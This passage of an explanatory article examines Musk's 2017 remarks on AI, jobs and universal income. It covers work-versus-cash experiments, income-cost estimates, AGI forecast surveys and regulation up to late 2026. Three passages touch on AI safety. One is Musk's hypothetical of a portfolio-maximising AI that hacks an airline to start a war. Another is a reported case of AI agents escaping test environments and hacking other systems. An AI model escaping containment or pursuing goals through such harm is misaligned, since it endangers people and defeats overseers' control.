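Musk called meaning "the much harder challenge", because many people get theirs from their jobs. The American trial's results hint that he was right to separate meaning from money. Recipients reported higher well-being in the first year, but returned to the control group's level in the second and third years, even though the payments continued. According to OpenResearch, the money also led them to consider work more important. But most of them had jobs throughout, so the trial can't show what happens to people who have money and no work.

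*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. The Rohingya are a Muslim minority who fled violence in Myanmar, and they have very few chances of paid work in the camps. The researchers randomly assigned 745 people to receive paid work, to receive cash of equal value without working, or to be in a control group. This design separates the effect of a job from the effect of its pay, which the basic income trials could not do.

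Work improved people's psychological well-being substantially more than the cash did. The researchers then offered the workers a chance to continue for a while without pay, and 66 percent were willing. Their willingness is striking because they were very poor, and it supports Musk's view that an income alone would leave something missing.

It is less clear what people without jobs are missing. A job in a camp gives people somewhere to go, company and a break from waiting, and they might get these in other ways. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that satisfaction comes from relationships, most of which people currently form through work. If he is right, a society without jobs would need other ways to bring people together, which is difficult but possible.

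Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still had no work. Pensioners aren't expected to have a job, so some of the misery of unemployment may come from being out of work when others are not. That part could shrink if few people worked, so Musk may have been too gloomy about such a world. The first people to lose their jobs would not get this relief, because most others would still be working.

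### From "basic" to "high" income

Musk no longer talks about a basic income. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, "We won't have universal basic income, we'll have universal high income". He also said there would come a point where "no job is needed" (Taylor, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*). By November 2025 he was predicting that work would be optional, like growing your own vegetables, within 10 to 20 years. His forecast in Dubai covered about the same length of time but predicted a much smaller change.

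Musk's account of the transition has also changed. At the White House on 29 September 2026, he was promising everyone better medical care than he gets himself when a reporter called out that people without jobs wouldn't have it. Musk replied, "Jobs have always changed", and gave the example of the people who once calculated bank interest by hand (Stanciuc, 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*). His reply is close to the economists' objection to his 2017 remarks.

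He has been vague about how a high income would work. In an April 2026 post, he called on the federal government to send out cheques, and argued that there would be no inflation because AI and robots would produce goods "far in excess of the increase in the money supply" (Washington Times, 2026). In July he told The Economist that the Treasury should "issue people checks", but gave no amount, eligibility rules or source of funding, according to Barrington's *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (2026).

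The inflation argument has some logic, since a government can create more money without pushing up prices if the economy produces more. But this would raise much less than a high income would cost. If US output grew by 7 percent a year, more than three times its usual rate, the government could add about $1.5 trillion to the roughly $22 trillion money supply in the first year, or about $4,500 a person. Paying everyone $20,000 a year this way would take growth of about 30 percent, far faster than any large economy has grown.

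The costs of a basic income are easy to underestimate. The economist Kent Smetters told Fortune (2026) that President Trump's promised one-time payment of $5,000 to every American adult would cost an estimated $1.35 trillion. Paying that amount every month would cost about $16 trillion a year, more than half of US GDP. Bourne estimates that even $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year, about half the federal budget. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser to India's finance ministry, wrote that Musk's plan would "bankrupt any government that attempts it", as quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*.

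Widerquist is much more optimistic about affordability. He estimates that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67 percent of national output, or a little over $800 billion a year. His payment is smaller than Bourne's, and he subtracts the extra tax that recipients pay, while Bourne multiplies the payment by the number of people. Someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax therefore adds nothing to Widerquist's total.

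But Widerquist's lower figure depends on taxing people who can afford it. Musk, who was worth about $681 billion in January 2026, would be one of them, and Widerquist criticises him for leaving out the taxes. Widerquist also considers "universal high income" little more than a new name for a generous basic income. Marinescu worries that those who grow rich from AI will later ask why they should pay for everyone else.

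## The warning about AI and the advice to governments

A universal high income depends on people keeping control of the machines that fund it, and Musk wasn't sure in Dubai that they would. According to Patel's *Elon Musk Wonders If Maybe Aliens Already Live Among Us*, Al Gergawi asked about 38 minutes into the video whether AI would end humanity or benefit it. Musk answered, "I think it's both". The World Governments Summit quotes him as suggesting that people imagine a visit from super-intelligent aliens "in let's say 10 years or 20 years at the most" (February 2027 to February 2037).

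The comparison with aliens is partly right as a guide for governments. Preparing before the aliens landed would make sense because nobody could know in advance whether they were friendly. But officials couldn't stop aliens from coming, whereas people are building AI and can study it, change it or slow it down as they go.

Musk called AGI, not narrow AI, "a dangerous situation." He said scientists can get "so engrossed in their work" that they miss its consequences, and he asked governments to "keep a close eye" on AI for the sake of public safety. In the published quotations, he does not name an agency, a test or a law, or explain how AGI would do harm.

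### From a close eye to a regulator

Musk was much more definite on 15 July 2017, when he spoke to US governors in Rhode Island. According to a transcript published by The Singju Post, he said governments usually regulate an industry only after years of accidents and public anger. He thought that was tolerable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because their failures hurt some people without threatening society as a whole. He believed AI did threaten society as a whole, so governments had to be "proactive in regulation, instead of reactive".

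He also said companies couldn't be relied on to slow down by themselves, because any company that held back while its competitors raced ahead would be crushed, and its shareholders know this. Only a regulator, he argued, could make them all pause at once.

As an example of the danger, Musk imagined an AI told to maximise the value of a share portfolio. It could buy defence shares, bet against consumer companies and start a war, perhaps by hacking an airline's computers to send a passenger plane over a war zone. The harm comes from a badly chosen goal and the ability to pursue it, not from hatred of people, so the story explains the control problem better than the aliens do.

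Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, objected that officials would be writing rules before they understood what they were regulating. If someone had described a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, he said, people would have wanted to ban it, and nobody would be using natural gas. Musk replied that a regulatory agency should first "gain insight" into what companies were doing and then write safety rules. He dismissed the idea that companies would leave for China, pointing out that Boeing hadn't.

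The first part of that reply is good, since an agency that only gathers information can't ban a useful technology by mistake. The Boeing comparison is weaker. An aircraft maker can't escape American safety rules by moving abroad, because its planes need approval to fly in the United States. But an AI system like the one in Musk's example could do damage from wherever its developers tested it, before they sold it to anyone.

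Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, told the technology site TechCrunch that month that such rules had nothing to apply to yet. He asked which behaviour Musk wanted to change, and suggested that regulating self-driving Teslas was more pressing. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" in a live broadcast, arguing that AI would make cars safer and help doctors diagnose illness. Musk tweeted that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

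Musk didn't need the insult, because he could answer that Zuckerberg's examples were both narrow AI, which Musk had excluded from his warning in Dubai. Brooks's question was harder, and Musk came closest to answering it on a Tesla earnings call on 2 August, which Korosec (2017) quotes in full in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*. He said government "insight is different from oversight", that insight should come first, and that he didn't want to stop AI development. On that view, secrecy was the first behaviour to change, and a government could require companies to disclose what they were building even if it didn't know what AGI would look like.

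### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey published three months after the Dubai talk, shows how Musk's dates compared with expert opinion. In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. Most of them gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

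The combined forecast gave this a 10 percent chance within nine years, by 2025, and a 50 percent chance within 45 years, by 2061. A straight line between those points gives about 23 percent by 2037, the end of Musk's window. So the researchers thought he was probably too early, but not absurdly so. They would have been more doubtful about AI comparable to super-intelligent aliens, which is a higher bar. Their median estimate was a 10 percent chance that AI would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching the survey's threshold.

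A later round of the survey, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents, 1,714 of whom answered this question, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The wording was nearly the same, except that respondents were now told to consider what was feasible rather than what companies would adopt. The forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, which implies a chance of roughly 30 percent by the end of Musk's window.

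These dates depend heavily on how the question was worded. Some respondents gave dates for when every occupation would be automated instead of every task, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The table shows the years by which researchers gave each a 50 percent chance of happening.

| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
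| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Even the way the question was asked changed the forecast. In 2023, people asked to name the year when high-level machine intelligence would become 50 percent likely put it 17 years away, while the answers of people asked how likely it was by particular years implied 34 years.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a slightly easier milestone. Its panel defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every desk job. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying 80 percent by 25 percent gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039, so even this panel thought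 AGI probably wouldn't arrive within Musk's window.

Such surveys can show whether a forecast is far from what specialists believe, and Musk's was early but within the range. They are poor evidence of when AGI will arrive. Researchers know AI but have no special training in forecasting, and nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. The researchers' forecast also moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, so it can't have been very firm.

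The surveys are better evidence about whether scientists are too engrossed in their work to consider its consequences, as Musk suggested, because the researchers only had to report their own opinions. In 2016, 48 percent wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks, and only 12 percent wanted less. By 2023, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, which is close to Musk's "both". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Many researchers have clearly thought about the consequences and carry on anyway, which the competition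 Musk described to the governors explains better than absent-mindedness does.

### How his dates look in late 2026

AI has improved much faster than most forecasters expected. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a maths problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

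AI already does what Musk described in parts of mathematics, where it outperforms the smartest people, but it doesn't yet do so in every field. Robots still can't do most physical work, and Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment. Musk's window runs from February 2027 to February 2037, so his prediction can't be proven wrong until then. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts now think superintelligence could arrive in 2027 because AI is speeding up AI research. The start of Musk's window still looks too soon, but 2037 looks much more plausible than it did to the researchers in 2016, or even to the panel that finished its forecasts in May 2026.

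Musk did worse when he was more precise. He later forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that forecast as missed. Even if AGI arrives within his window, that won't show he was right about the danger, which depends on whether people can control AGI.

### What governments can now see

Governments have far more power to monitor AI than they had in 2017. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with over $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In Musk's terms, these laws provide insight, although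 most of it comes from the companies themselves. They are weaker as oversight because New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026, it has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

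There is no evidence that the Dubai interview led to any of these laws. As written, they all go further than Musk's advice there to "keep a close eye" on AI. But none of them creates the regulator he described to the governors, one that companies must convince before they can proceed.

The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations would show how far the Commission's powers reach, because some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the law is weakest before a company has a product to sell, which is when the kind of danger Musk described could first appear.

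In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations published *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. Almost all of the 350 foreign policy specialists surveyed said governments were failing to keep pace with AI.

### Musk's return visits

Musk repeated the warning at the summit by video link on 15 February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. He told Al Gergawi that governments should regulate AI as they regulate cars, aircraft and medicine, and that he considered AI a bigger risk than any of them. The National quoted him as saying that regulation might "slow down AI a little bit", but that this "could be a good thing".

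About three weeks later, on 9 March, he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada. He then signed an open letter, published on 22 March, that called on all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He announced xAI in July.

At the 2025 summit, eight years to the day after the first interview, Musk promoted xAI's new chatbot, Grok 3. *Elon Musk asks US to ‘delete all agencies, mind its own business’* (Saseendran, 2025) reports that he called it "scary smart" and hoped no other AI would ever be better again. He also attacked OpenAI for chasing profit, shortly after leading a $97.4 billion bid for it. The article includes no warning about AI's dangers. By then Musk was working for President Trump on cutting the US government, and he wanted to "delete entire agencies". In 2017 he had wanted the government to set up a new agency, though his 2025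 remark wasn't about AI regulators.

Starting xAI is consistent with his argument about competition. If every company has to race until a regulator stops them all, someone who fears the outcome may prefer to be in the race. Musk had already helped found OpenAI in 2015. But xAI adds to the pressure he told the governors was dangerous, and it gives him a commercial interest in which companies regulators slow down and by how much.
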